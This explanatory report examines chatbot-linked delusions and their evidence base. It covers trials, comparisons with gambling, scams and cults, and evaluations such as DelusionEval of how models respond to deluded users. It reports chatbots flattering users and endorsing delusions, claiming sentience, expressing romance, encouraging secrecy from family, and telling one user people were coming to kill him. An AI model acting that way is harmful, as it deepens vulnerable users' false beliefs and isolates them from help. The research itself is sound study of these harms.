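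### What randomised experiments have found

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner changes people over time. They made five versions of the language model Llama, from cold and formal to very warm, using a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

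The warmer versions increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder versions. They also increased how conscious AI seemed to people by 11 points and the belief that it really is conscious by 5, although most participants still did not believe it. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on that belief a month later.

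The warmer versions had no discernible effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on one of loneliness and social connection. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues think the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful, because that group did about as well as people who had only one conversation.

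Belief in AI consciousness was also the most common theme in the delusional reports to the Human Line. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can move ordinary people towards that belief, but the belief is not a mental illness. Psychosis was not among the trial's outcomes, and the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect on it. At the usual rate, about 0.04 first episodes would be expected among 2,028 people in four weeks, and even a tenfold increase in risk would most likely have produced none. Participants were supposed to talk to the model for at most about three and a half hours in total, whereas Brooks's conversation lasted 300 hours.

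*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with an AI agent's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. It had much the same effect as giving them only evidence that confirmed their guesses.

These experiments make it more plausible that a chatbot can mislead a healthy person. That may be enough to explain some cases in which nobody has found an illness, and someone who spends their savings because of a false belief loses the money whether or not they are ill. But overconfidence in a puzzle is very different from a delusion that survives weeks of contrary evidence.

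### The "amplification spiral"

In June 2026, psychiatrists from King's College London and a German university proposed a more specific mechanism, which they call the "amplification spiral". According to Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrists think three features of chatbots become dangerous in combination. Chatbots copy the user's way of speaking, which builds trust. They tailor their replies to the user's ideas and history, so they seem to think like the user too. They also avoid contradicting the user. The psychiatrists argue that a chatbot can therefore help construct a delusion.

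The hypothesis also includes factors in the user, such as existing mental illness, susceptibility to social influence and the ordinary tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Missed meals and lost sleep may make matters worse. Dupré reports that all this was proposed as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Researchers could test whether the combination of flattery and access to the user's history matters by removing one feature at a time. If it does, a chatbot that only flatters should do much less harm than one with both features. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers a little evidence on personalisation. Giving some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them, but had no effect on most other outcomes. Personalisation might have a larger effect on someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with the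 chatbot.

### Studies that could decide the question

The most useful study would enroll a large group of young adults before any of them fell ill and, with their consent, link dated chat logs to sleep records and later diagnoses. Researchers would have to compare people who became psychotic with similar people who did not. They should also disregard chatbot use in the months just before diagnosis, because psychosis often develops gradually and heavy use then could be an early symptom.

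UCSF and Stanford planned a smaller version that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. It could help show whether heavy use or symptoms came first. But a study of people who are already patients can't show how much heavy use raises the risk of becoming one.

Companies could learn more from features they release to some users before others. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory for paying subscribers first, it created two groups that researchers could in principle have compared, after allowing for earlier differences between them. Ten million users would have about 220 first episodes in a month at the usual rate. A 50% increase would stand out, but a 10% increase would be hard to tell from chance. The company would also need a lawful way to find out who had been diagnosed.

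A randomised trial could test whether heavy chatbot use worsens illness without making anyone worse. Researchers could offer half of a group of patients with psychosis help avoiding chatbots at night, and give the other half usual care. If the first half slept better and had fewer relapses, that would support the view that heavy use worsens illness. If that half used chatbots much less but did no better, heavy use would look more like a symptom.

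Finding out whether chatbots cause psychotic illness would take years of follow-up. People whose psychosis was caused by a chatbot should relapse less often than other first-episode patients once they stop using it. The hardest case to detect would be an illness that a chatbot caused to start earlier than it otherwise would have, because these patients would relapse as often as other first-episode patients. The only sign might be fewer new cases than expected some years later.

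## How do these harms compare with those of other technologies?

Harm from a long chatbot conversation can unfold much like an investment scam or recruitment into a closed religious group, but usually no scammer or leader collects the money. When a user spends his savings on a project the chatbot endorsed, the chatbot's maker typically gets a subscription fee at most, and the rest goes to developers, shops and landlords. Researchers have measured some of the older harms, especially those of gambling and social media, far better than those of chatbots.

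| | Who profits | Does anyone intend to deceive? | How money is lost | How people are cut off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | The company, mainly through subscriptions | Usually nobody, though lawsuits allege manipulative design | Projects, lost work, debt | Hours of use, quarrels over beliefs, sometimes the chatbot's advice | Case reports, chat logs, trials of milder effects |
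| Online gambling | The operator, from gamblers' losses | Usually not about the bet itself | Bets, then borrowing | Time, secrecy, debt | Bank and credit records |
| Investment and romance scams | Criminals | Yes | Payments to the scammer | Secrecy, a false friend or partner | Complaints to government agencies |
| Social media | The platform, through advertising | Not usually the platform, but some users do | Mostly through scams and purchases | Time | Large randomised trials, but of mood |
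| Conspiracy movements | Influencers and sellers | Some do, but many believe what they spread | Donations, merchandise | Quarrels with relatives | Surveys, families' accounts |
| High-demand groups | The leader or organisation | Varies | Donations, unpaid work | Rules about outsiders, shunning | Accounts by former members and relatives |
| Companion apps | The company, through subscriptions and purchases | Usually not, though the app plays a friend or partner | Fees | Time, attachment | Case reports, surveys |

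### Gambling

Bank records provide the best evidence on gambling, because they don't depend on what a gambler remembers or admits. The University of Oxford's *Gambling research* (2021) summarises a study in which Naomi Muggleton and colleagues followed the spending of more than 100,000 people in 2018. The average spent on gambling that year was £1,345, but the median was £125. The top 1% of gamblers spent 58% of their income on gambling.

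When the average is more than ten times the median, a small number of people account for most of the money. Losses on chatbot-endorsed projects may be just as uneven, but they would be harder to trace than payments to a bookmaker, which are easy to recognise on a bank statement. A payment to a freelance developer looks the same whether or not a chatbot praised the project.

The heavier gamblers were more likely to spend money at night, and they travelled less and spent less on social activities, which resembles the lost sleep and withdrawal in many chatbot cases. About half of the highest spenders were already gambling heavily three years earlier, but roughly 7% had not been gambling six months before. Allan Brooks went from asking a chatbot about pi to warning the security services in nine days, though cases that reach the press are probably among the fastest.

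Muggleton says it is unclear whether gambling causes these problems or whether bookmakers disproportionately reach people who are already vulnerable. Her data also leave out cash bets. More than thirty American states have legalised mobile sports betting since 2018, which gave economists a better test of cause because they could compare those states with states that had not. According to the New York Fed's *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), legalisation raised spending at online sportsbooks about tenfold.

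Only about 3% of the population took up betting, but the New York Fed found that credit delinquency in the whole population rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Delinquency here means being 90 days late on any credit product, according to CBS News. If all the additional delinquent people were new bettors, about one in ten new bettors had fallen seriously behind. The true share may be lower, because one person's betting can also leave a spouse unable to pay.

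No comparable study of chatbots is possible, because ChatGPT became available in every state at once.

### Investment and romance scams

According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI's internet crime centre received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $8.65 billion, or about $118,500 per complaint. It received 23,159 complaints about romance scams, with reported losses of $929 million, or about $40,100 per complaint.

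Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency scams. Organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. The scammers make contact by text message, social media or a dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging platform. They often introduce the victim to a group of supposed industry insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site that shows fake profits, and the scammers offer loans so the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Others may later offer to recover the money, which is another scam.

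The fake profits have much the same effect as the false test results ChatGPT gave Brooks. In both cases the person sees apparent proof of success that they don't know how to check, and trust usually comes first. The FTC describes romance scammers as people who build a relationship over time until "one day, the conversation turns to money". A difference is that the scammer knows the profits are fake and has planned the conversation to lead to a request for money.

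Scammers also benefit when a victim keeps the relationship secret, since a sceptical relative might stop the next payment. ChatGPT's remark to James that his cover story "buys us time" could easily have come from a scammer, but in his case no one stood to gain from the extra time.

The typical loss in a romance scam is much smaller than the average. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports that the FTC recorded $1.16 billion in losses from 55,604 complaints in the first nine months of 2025, an average of nearly $21,000. The FTC puts the loss at $2,020 per person in 2025, which must be a median and is about a tenth of that average. Its web page gives the year's total as $1.48 million, evidently a slip for $1.48 billion given the nine-month figure.

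Official totals for scams are also incomplete. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports an FTC figure of $7.9 billion for investment scams. This can't be added to the FBI's $8.65 billion because a victim may report to both agencies, and the sum would still leave out the many victims who report to neither.

These billions can't fairly be compared with the $1 million or more that the Human Line Project has recorded in spending on delusional projects. The FBI's centre has been taking complaints for 25 years and now receives almost 3,000 a day, while the Human Line is a small support group. Someone who spent money on an app that failed also has little reason to report a crime. Individual losses are slightly easier to compare. The tens of thousands of dollars that Joe Alary says he lost would be well below the average loss reported in investment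 fraud complaints, but more than most victims of romance scams lose.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints are about crimes in which somebody used AI, for example to impersonate another person. They don't include cases in which a chatbot endorsed a user's invention.

### Social media

Evidence on social media is stronger than evidence on chatbots in one important respect, because researchers have paid large numbers of randomly chosen users to stop. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups knew they were in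 a study about giving up social media.

Afterwards everyone rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Six weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the team allowed for the many outcomes they had tested. An effect of 0.060 means that a randomly chosen person from the six-week group would feel better than one from the one-week group only about 52% of the time.

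Smaller trials have found larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and estimated an improvement in depressive symptoms of 0.25 standard deviations. However, depression is a different outcome from general mood, and results varied considerably across the ten trials. People who know they are giving something up for their health may also expect to feel better, which could inflate the estimate. Allcott's comparison group took a one-week break, which reduced this problem and is one reason to give the smaller figure more weight.

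Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots found no discernible effect on mental health, but it was too small to reliably detect an effect the size of Facebook's. Chatbots might therefore still affect ordinary users' mood about as much as Facebook does.

Allcott and colleagues also found that the usual surveys comparing users with non-users would have given biased answers, and that the direction of the bias was unpredictable. Much of the research on chatbots uses similar surveys and may have the same problem. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Someone who gives up a chatbot may likewise spend the time on other apps instead of with friends.

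None of this research directly addresses the severe cases. The deactivation trials measured mood over four weeks, not effects on savings or marriages. Social media's clearest link with financial loss is indirect, since investment scammers find some of their victims there.

### Conspiracy movements

Unlike believers in a conspiracy theory, a chatbot user often has nobody else who shares their belief, which can make a large difference to how the belief ends. Some Human Line members stopped believing when they learned that strangers had received the same story from ChatGPT. By contrast, a follower of QAnon, the theory that a secret group of child abusers controls world events, is likely to find it reassuring that thousands of people agree.

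Relatives of conspiracy believers describe arguments and long silences that closely resemble those in the chatbot cases, but there is no reliable count of the families that conspiracy movements have divided. Research has established more about who believes conspiracy theories. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on delusion-proneness, a tendency towards delusion-like thinking that varies across the population. People with more of this tendency were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and less likely to change their minds. A similar tendency could make some people more susceptible to a chatbot's false claims, though these studies did not test that.

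Conspiracy theories also raise the question of when a shared belief counts as a delusion. Under the World Health Organization's diagnostic handbook, a belief that other people in the culture accept is not a delusion. Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which about 10% of adults believed that AI was already conscious. The same belief is the most common theme in the reports of delusions to the Human Line. A rater who reads only that someone believes ChatGPT is conscious therefore can't tell whether the belief is a delusion. Bokhari and colleagues recommend looking at how firmly the person holds the belief, how much of their life it takes up and how much harm it does them.

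Money is less central to most conspiracy movements than to scams. Influencers may sell books, supplements or subscriptions to believers, but many people who spread the theories believe them and gain nothing. In that respect they are more like the chatbot user who writes to officials about a discovery than the chatbot itself.

### High-demand groups

High-demand groups are religious or other groups that claim most of a member's time, money and loyalty. A leader or organisation usually receives the donations and the unpaid work. Some groups tell members to avoid relatives who have left, so anyone who leaves may lose their whole social circle. Hannah Madden's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told her she could ignore her family, but she did not face punishment from a group if she contacted her parents.

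Pollak and colleagues see a common structure in charismatic religion, relationships between gurus and students, cults, and coercive partnerships. Two people become close, one has much more power than the other, and they check their beliefs less often against the outside world. Under those conditions, susceptible people can develop strange or harmful beliefs. Long chatbot conversations clearly share the closeness and the lack of outside checks. The imbalance of power fits less well, because the user can close the chat at any time and the chatbot mostly follows the user's lead, whereas a guru has his own aims. But a user who thinks the chatbot is all-knowing may defer to it as a student does to a guru.

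Speed is another difference. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied how people come to experience an invisible being as real, a process she calls kindling. In charismatic churches, members practise for months before they hear God's voice as something outside themselves. Members of "tulpa" communities spend months imagining a companion until it seems to act by itself. At first, they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. Pollak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can greatly shorten the process because it supplies the other side immediately. They add that a religious community may notice when a member is in trouble, a protection that someone alone with a chatbot lacks.

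Most evidence on closed groups comes from former members and worried relatives, so it probably over-represents bad outcomes, as the Human Line reports do.

### Companion apps

Companion apps are the closest comparison because they use much the same technology as general-purpose chatbots. Their makers want users to form a bond with the companion, and they sell subscriptions and extras to those who do. Users generally know that the companion is software. The dispute is over how far a company may go in making it seem otherwise.

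Companion apps account for few of the reports to the Human Line, but they have far fewer users than ChatGPT. Severe cases have occurred, including one in 2021 in which a Replika companion encouraged a British teenager's plan to kill the Queen.

Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells a BBC investigation of Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland. After his cat died, he began spending hours a day with Ani, an animated character inside xAI's general-purpose chatbot, Grok. Ani reportedly told him that he was helping it become fully conscious and that xAI staff were monitoring them. It gave the names of real people connected with the company, which he took as confirmation. Later it told him that people were coming to kill him, and he went outside at three in the morning with a hammer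 and a knife. Nobody came, and he has since said that he could have hurt someone.

People can also use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion even if it has no special character. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. How a person uses a chatbot may therefore matter more than how its maker describes it. There is too little research on financial loss or estrangement among companion-app users to say whether those apps do more harm per user.

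### Delusions about earlier media

In 1810 the English apothecary John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations on an "influencing machine". These imagined machines used the most advanced technology of their time, but the patients could not fully explain how the machines worked.

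Psychiatric patients have used new media to explain their experiences. Slovenian researchers examined 120 psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 and found that delusions of influence and control increased after radio and television arrived. In records from an American hospital, technology-themed delusions also became more common over the twentieth century, and they involved radar and the telephone as well as radio and television. Doctors reported a delusion about the internet in 1997. Later, five patients who thought their lives were being secretly filmed and broadcast compared themselves to the hero of *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film.

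At one American clinic, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions between 2016 and 2024 had a delusion about technology. The odds of having one rose by about 15% with each year of admission. Over eight years that would about triple the odds, but the data are also consistent with anything from almost no change to a ninefold increase.

Psychiatrists call this pattern pathoplasticity. Culture shapes what a delusion is about, while the underlying themes, such as surveillance and control, stay much the same. Several patients with delusions about the internet had never used it. Everyday faults can set off a fear, as when a patient sees a Wi-Fi router restart and concludes that someone has hacked it.

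Bokhari and colleagues, who review this history, admit a weakness in the idea. Whatever new technology appears in patients' delusions, a psychiatrist can say afterwards that culture supplied it. A stricter test would be to predict which themes will appear and which will fade, and nobody has done that.

### Is the threat new?

Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, two Swedish psychologists, draw on this history in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. They argue that patients in every period have attributed meaning and intention to the media around them, and they therefore call "AI psychosis" a "contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". Older cases give their argument some further support. In 2011, Israeli doctors described three people with no psychiatric history who became psychotic in connection with internet use. The patients were inexperienced with the technology and had been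 lonely or had recently lost someone. The claim that healthy people were falling ill was therefore made about the internet well before chatbots.

The usual argument for distinguishing chatbots from television is that chatbots respond to the user. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Scientific American that chatbots hold conversations, show signs of empathy and reinforce users' beliefs, and that this feedback "may potentially deepen and sustain delusions in a way we have not seen before." Hudon and Stip likewise point to a chatbot's constant responses, its mirroring of emotion and its availability at any hour.

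If a patient believes that a newsreader is sending him secret messages, anyone who plays back the broadcast will find an ordinary news programme. Brooks was wrong about the mathematics, but his chat log shows that ChatGPT did tell him he had "pierced the veil".

Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity may change the level of risk, so they disagree with the other side less than the title of their commentary suggests. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that both views can be true, because AI can start a downward spiral without creating the biological conditions for delusion.

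The history can't show whether chatbots have made more people ill. The Slovenian and American records describe what patients' delusions were about, and radio could have changed those themes without making more people psychotic.

The kinds of delusion may differ. In the American records, 78 of 102 cases involved persecution, whereas the clear delusions reported to the Human Line were most often grandiose. This might be because chatbots, unlike radios, praise their users. But it could also reflect how the cases were collected, since the American patients were in a psychiatric hospital and people who feel persecuted by an AI may be unwilling to fill in an online form about it.

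Interactivity also affects treatment. In a 2005 case, a therapist and a patient with a delusion about the internet used the internet to test the delusion's predictions, and the results contradicted it. A patient who tries to do the same with a chatbot may get reassurance instead, as Brooks did.

### Is spiralism a cult?

In 2025 Adele Lopez, a software engineer, noticed that users of different chatbots were posting very similar mystical texts. She wrote about them on the online forum LessWrong and named the pattern spiralism. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes groups on Reddit and Discord whose members share words such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice", and especially the symbol of a spiral. Brinsa, summarising a report in The Verge, adds that users felt a duty to tell others and that, according to Lopez, the chatbots recruited them.

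Spiralism has a shared doctrine and a mission, as cults typically do, and some press reports call it a cult, but it has no known leader. Pollak and colleagues offer another explanation for the common vocabulary. Language models are trained on the same spiritual and philosophical writing, and some drift towards awakening and cosmic unity even in conversations between two models. Thousands of users could therefore receive similar revelations separately and meet online afterwards. Members may then take the similarity as proof that they have found something real, although it is better evidence that they were using similar software.

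Reports conflict on how successful the movement has been. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes *Rolling Stone* as saying that many users are "working in tandem to spread their techno-gospel". According to Brinsa, many of the accounts got little or no response, and some seemed to address future AI models instead of people, hoping their posts would become training data. Both could be true if the movement is a loose collection of people in which a few groups are active and most members have no audience.

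TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that posts about spiralism fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. But Lopez said that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. The fall suggests that the movement depended heavily on one model. It may exaggerate the loss of interest, because chatbots wrote many of the posts, and users whose new chatbot won't write them may still believe. The accounts that continued show that some people stayed committed after the model was retired, or that they found a way to get similar replies from a newer one.

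For most of the people involved, spiralism seems as similar to fan fiction or an online hobby group as to a cult. The published reports do not describe a spiralist organisation that collects members' savings, controls whom they see or punishes those who leave. Some spiritual influencers have tried to profit from the trend, and their followers may face more conventional risks. Spiralism most resembles a cult in the private conversations, where a chatbot may tell a user that the two of them have a mission and that nobody else will understand.

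### Where the comparison fails

A bookmaker earns the money its customers lose, so those who lose the most can be its most profitable customers. A chatbot company has a weaker financial interest in a user's ruin. A year of ChatGPT Plus would have cost Alary $240, or 2% of what he spent on code. Subscribers also pay the same fee however long they talk, while longer conversations raise the company's computing costs.

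The company still gains if an agreeable chatbot keeps people subscribing, which is a reason to worry about sycophancy, but this is very different from planning to take a victim's money. A scammer chooses a victim, learns what the victim has and stops when the money is gone. ChatGPT was not designed to take Dennis Biesma's savings, and it would have kept responding to him as Eva after he had spent them.

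This difference limits what banks and police can do. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Investigators in such cases can look for the criminals' accounts and warn the people paying into them. When a chatbot user hires a developer, the account belongs to someone doing honest work, so the bank has no fraud to report.

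In another way, chatbots should be easier to deal with than scams, because a few companies run the most popular chatbots and each can change how its model responds to millions of people with a single update. If the police close one scam centre, other gangs carry on with their own scripts.

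## Do newer chatbots still feed such beliefs, and which safeguards help?

Newer chatbots still feed delusional beliefs, but the best of them do it much less often than GPT-4o did. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Replacing old models is therefore the best-supported safeguard. Break reminders, crisis routing and memory controls have much less evidence behind them.

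### Real conversations, replayed to newer models

DelusionEval tests newer models on passages from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 harmed users described earlier. Moore and eleven co-authors selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages. They gave each model a passage cut off after one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply for the behaviour they were testing. The team discarded each reply and returned to the original transcript for the next test, so all the models answered the same messages, often after an older chatbot had already endorsed the delusion.

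The 16 behaviours fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, relationship with the user, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same passages. Mystical or metaphysical themes, which are not always harmful, made up about two thirds of GPT-5.4's 15.6%. The table shows some of the individual behaviours as percentages of replies.

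| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
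| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Newer or larger models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

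Even GPT-5.4 sometimes failed badly. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 said the user had made it "feel what it means to be the one who is reset." The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini instead replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

Every model did better than the original chatbots on the delusional group, but this comparison exaggerates the progress. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet the rate of the behaviour fell from 86.2% in the originals to 50.3% when the team reran GPT-4o. The team had chosen passages that contained the behaviour, so the same model would probably look better on a second attempt anyway. The original chats may also have included company instructions, saved memories or a different version of GPT-4o. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun, and that difference is still large.

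The percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because the team sought out harmful passages. The scoring is also imperfect, since GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time in earlier checks. The sample of 18 users is very small, although leaving out any one of them did not reverse the main comparisons. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

### Longer histories and missing memories

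GPT-5.4, one of the best performers, got worse when the team included more of the original conversation before the passage. This could have happened because a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to continue, so the team estimated the effect of length while holding constant how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behaviour, such as romantic interest, by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

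The team added at most 400 messages, while the longest conversation in the logs had more than 5,000. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or changes once old text drops out of the context.

DelusionEval also included no memory feature, so its scores may be too favourable to chatbots that bring a user's old claims into new chats.

Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. For GPT-5.4, extra reasoning lowered delusional behaviour by 2.6 points, which could be chance. The reasoning text of a larger Qwen model suggests one explanation. When a user wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's beginnings and autonomy, the model reasoned that it should not claim real sentience, but that it could be "alive" within what it took to be creative writing. It then told the user, "this is the mission I was born for." The user never saw the reasoning, so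 the distinction it drew did not protect them.

### When distress comes with a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues tested whether a chatbot responds differently to the same distress when the user is also deluded. They built 30 fictional users from features of 40 real cases and had a language model play each one in 16-turn conversations. In one version, the user became increasingly distressed and eventually mentioned self-harm or harming someone else. In the matched version, the user went through the same stages but also held a delusion, for example that the AI was a god.

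GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. The rate was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. During the crisis stage, one of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to outside support in 37.2% of replies when the user was not deluded, but in only 8.3% when the user was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was deluded.

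The weaker models could detect distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to rate it during the last four turns, they gave at least 88% of messages from deluded users the highest rating, "moderate".

One reason may be that each reply that accepts the user's premise makes it harder for the chatbot to change course in the next. Longer runs of such replies were associated with fewer interventions in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation was slightly positive in the ordinary ones. Sympathy for the user's feelings was associated with fewer interventions to about the same extent in both. So accepting the belief, more than showing sympathy, seems to be the problem specific to deluded users.

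The team then tried seven ways of prompting the four weaker models before each reply. Asking them to assess the user's distress cut the odds of enabling harm by 64% in ordinary conversations (an odds ratio of 0.36). In conversations involving a delusion, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as high, or about 0.97, so the prompt had almost no benefit. A permanent safety instruction did not clearly reduce support for delusions either.

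The only method that made interventions more likely had the model first judge whether the user seemed deluded, then write itself a recommendation for how to respond, and only then reply. Interventions were still less common than in the ordinary conversations. Asking for a summary of the chat first made them less likely, perhaps because the model was repeating the delusion to itself. This could be a problem for products that replace old messages with a summary, although the study did not test any.

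These results come from simulated users, whose later messages depended on the chatbot's earlier replies, so the seven methods were not tested on identical conversations. The results are most useful to developers who build on smaller open models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 already scored so near the maximum that the extra prompts barely changed their scores.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also found that chatbots did not always act when they recognized a problem. GPT-5.1 Instant began describing the simulated user's experiences in clinical terms on day 7 of 30, and did so steadily from day 21. It never suggested taking a break from the chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.5 suggested it on 23 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never settled on a clinical explanation, even as the user's condition got worse. Each model had only one conversation, so some of the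 differences could be due to chance.

### Are researchers testing the chatbot that people use?

Companies may add instructions and filters to their apps and websites that are missing from the developer interface most researchers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the ChatGPT website with the developer interface for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, grand discoveries and distorted time. Research assistants at Princeton copied messages by hand between ChatGPT and a model that played the user.

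GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface than on the website. Its harmful behaviours, weighted by strength, were nearly twice as common there, and it referred users to help 40 times less often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse on the website. Testing a model through the developer interface could therefore make it look either more or less dangerous than it is on the website.

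On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models referred users to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user whose condition is worsening is more likely to need help.

GPT-5 also had trouble telling what was physically happening. One simulated user claimed to be phoning a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital, all while continuing to type, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout. In this sort of test, a referral counts as a success even if nobody has made a call.

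A model's published score may not hold when the test is repeated, even if the model's name hasn't changed. When tested through the developer interface in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When the test was repeated in early October, the proportions had reversed. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the change, but outsiders can't confirm that.

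The audit was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. It used ChatGPT's temporary chats, so it could not test memory. Transluce later used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to compare the interfaces. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners listing crisis resources. Both studies may be right, because the audit's large gap may have been peculiar to GPT-4o, which Transluce could no longer test in its app.

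### What the companies changed

OpenAI says it consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the October 2025 update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% on a set of difficult conversations about psychosis and related symptoms. For emotional dependence, it rose from 50% to 97%.

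Clinicians who read the replies saw less improvement. According to Platformer, they counted 39% to 52% fewer bad replies than from GPT-4o, and they disagreed with each other on up to 29% of judgements about what was desirable. Their count doesn't contradict the larger improvement, because the two figures use different comparison models. Even a 92% score on a company's rules doesn't mean that experts agree the rules are right.

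Anthropic tested whether newer models could recover from a bad start by having them continue real crisis conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. The test is demanding and similar in design to DelusionEval, but Anthropic chose the conversations and decided what was appropriate.

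Transluce's sample ends with models released in July 2026, so the companies' own reports are the main evidence on models released that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on all its tests of hard conversations, in which signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually and no single message reveals them. It also describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This could catch a crisis that develops over many chats, but it may miss a calm, slowly growing delusion that shows few signs of self-harm or violence.

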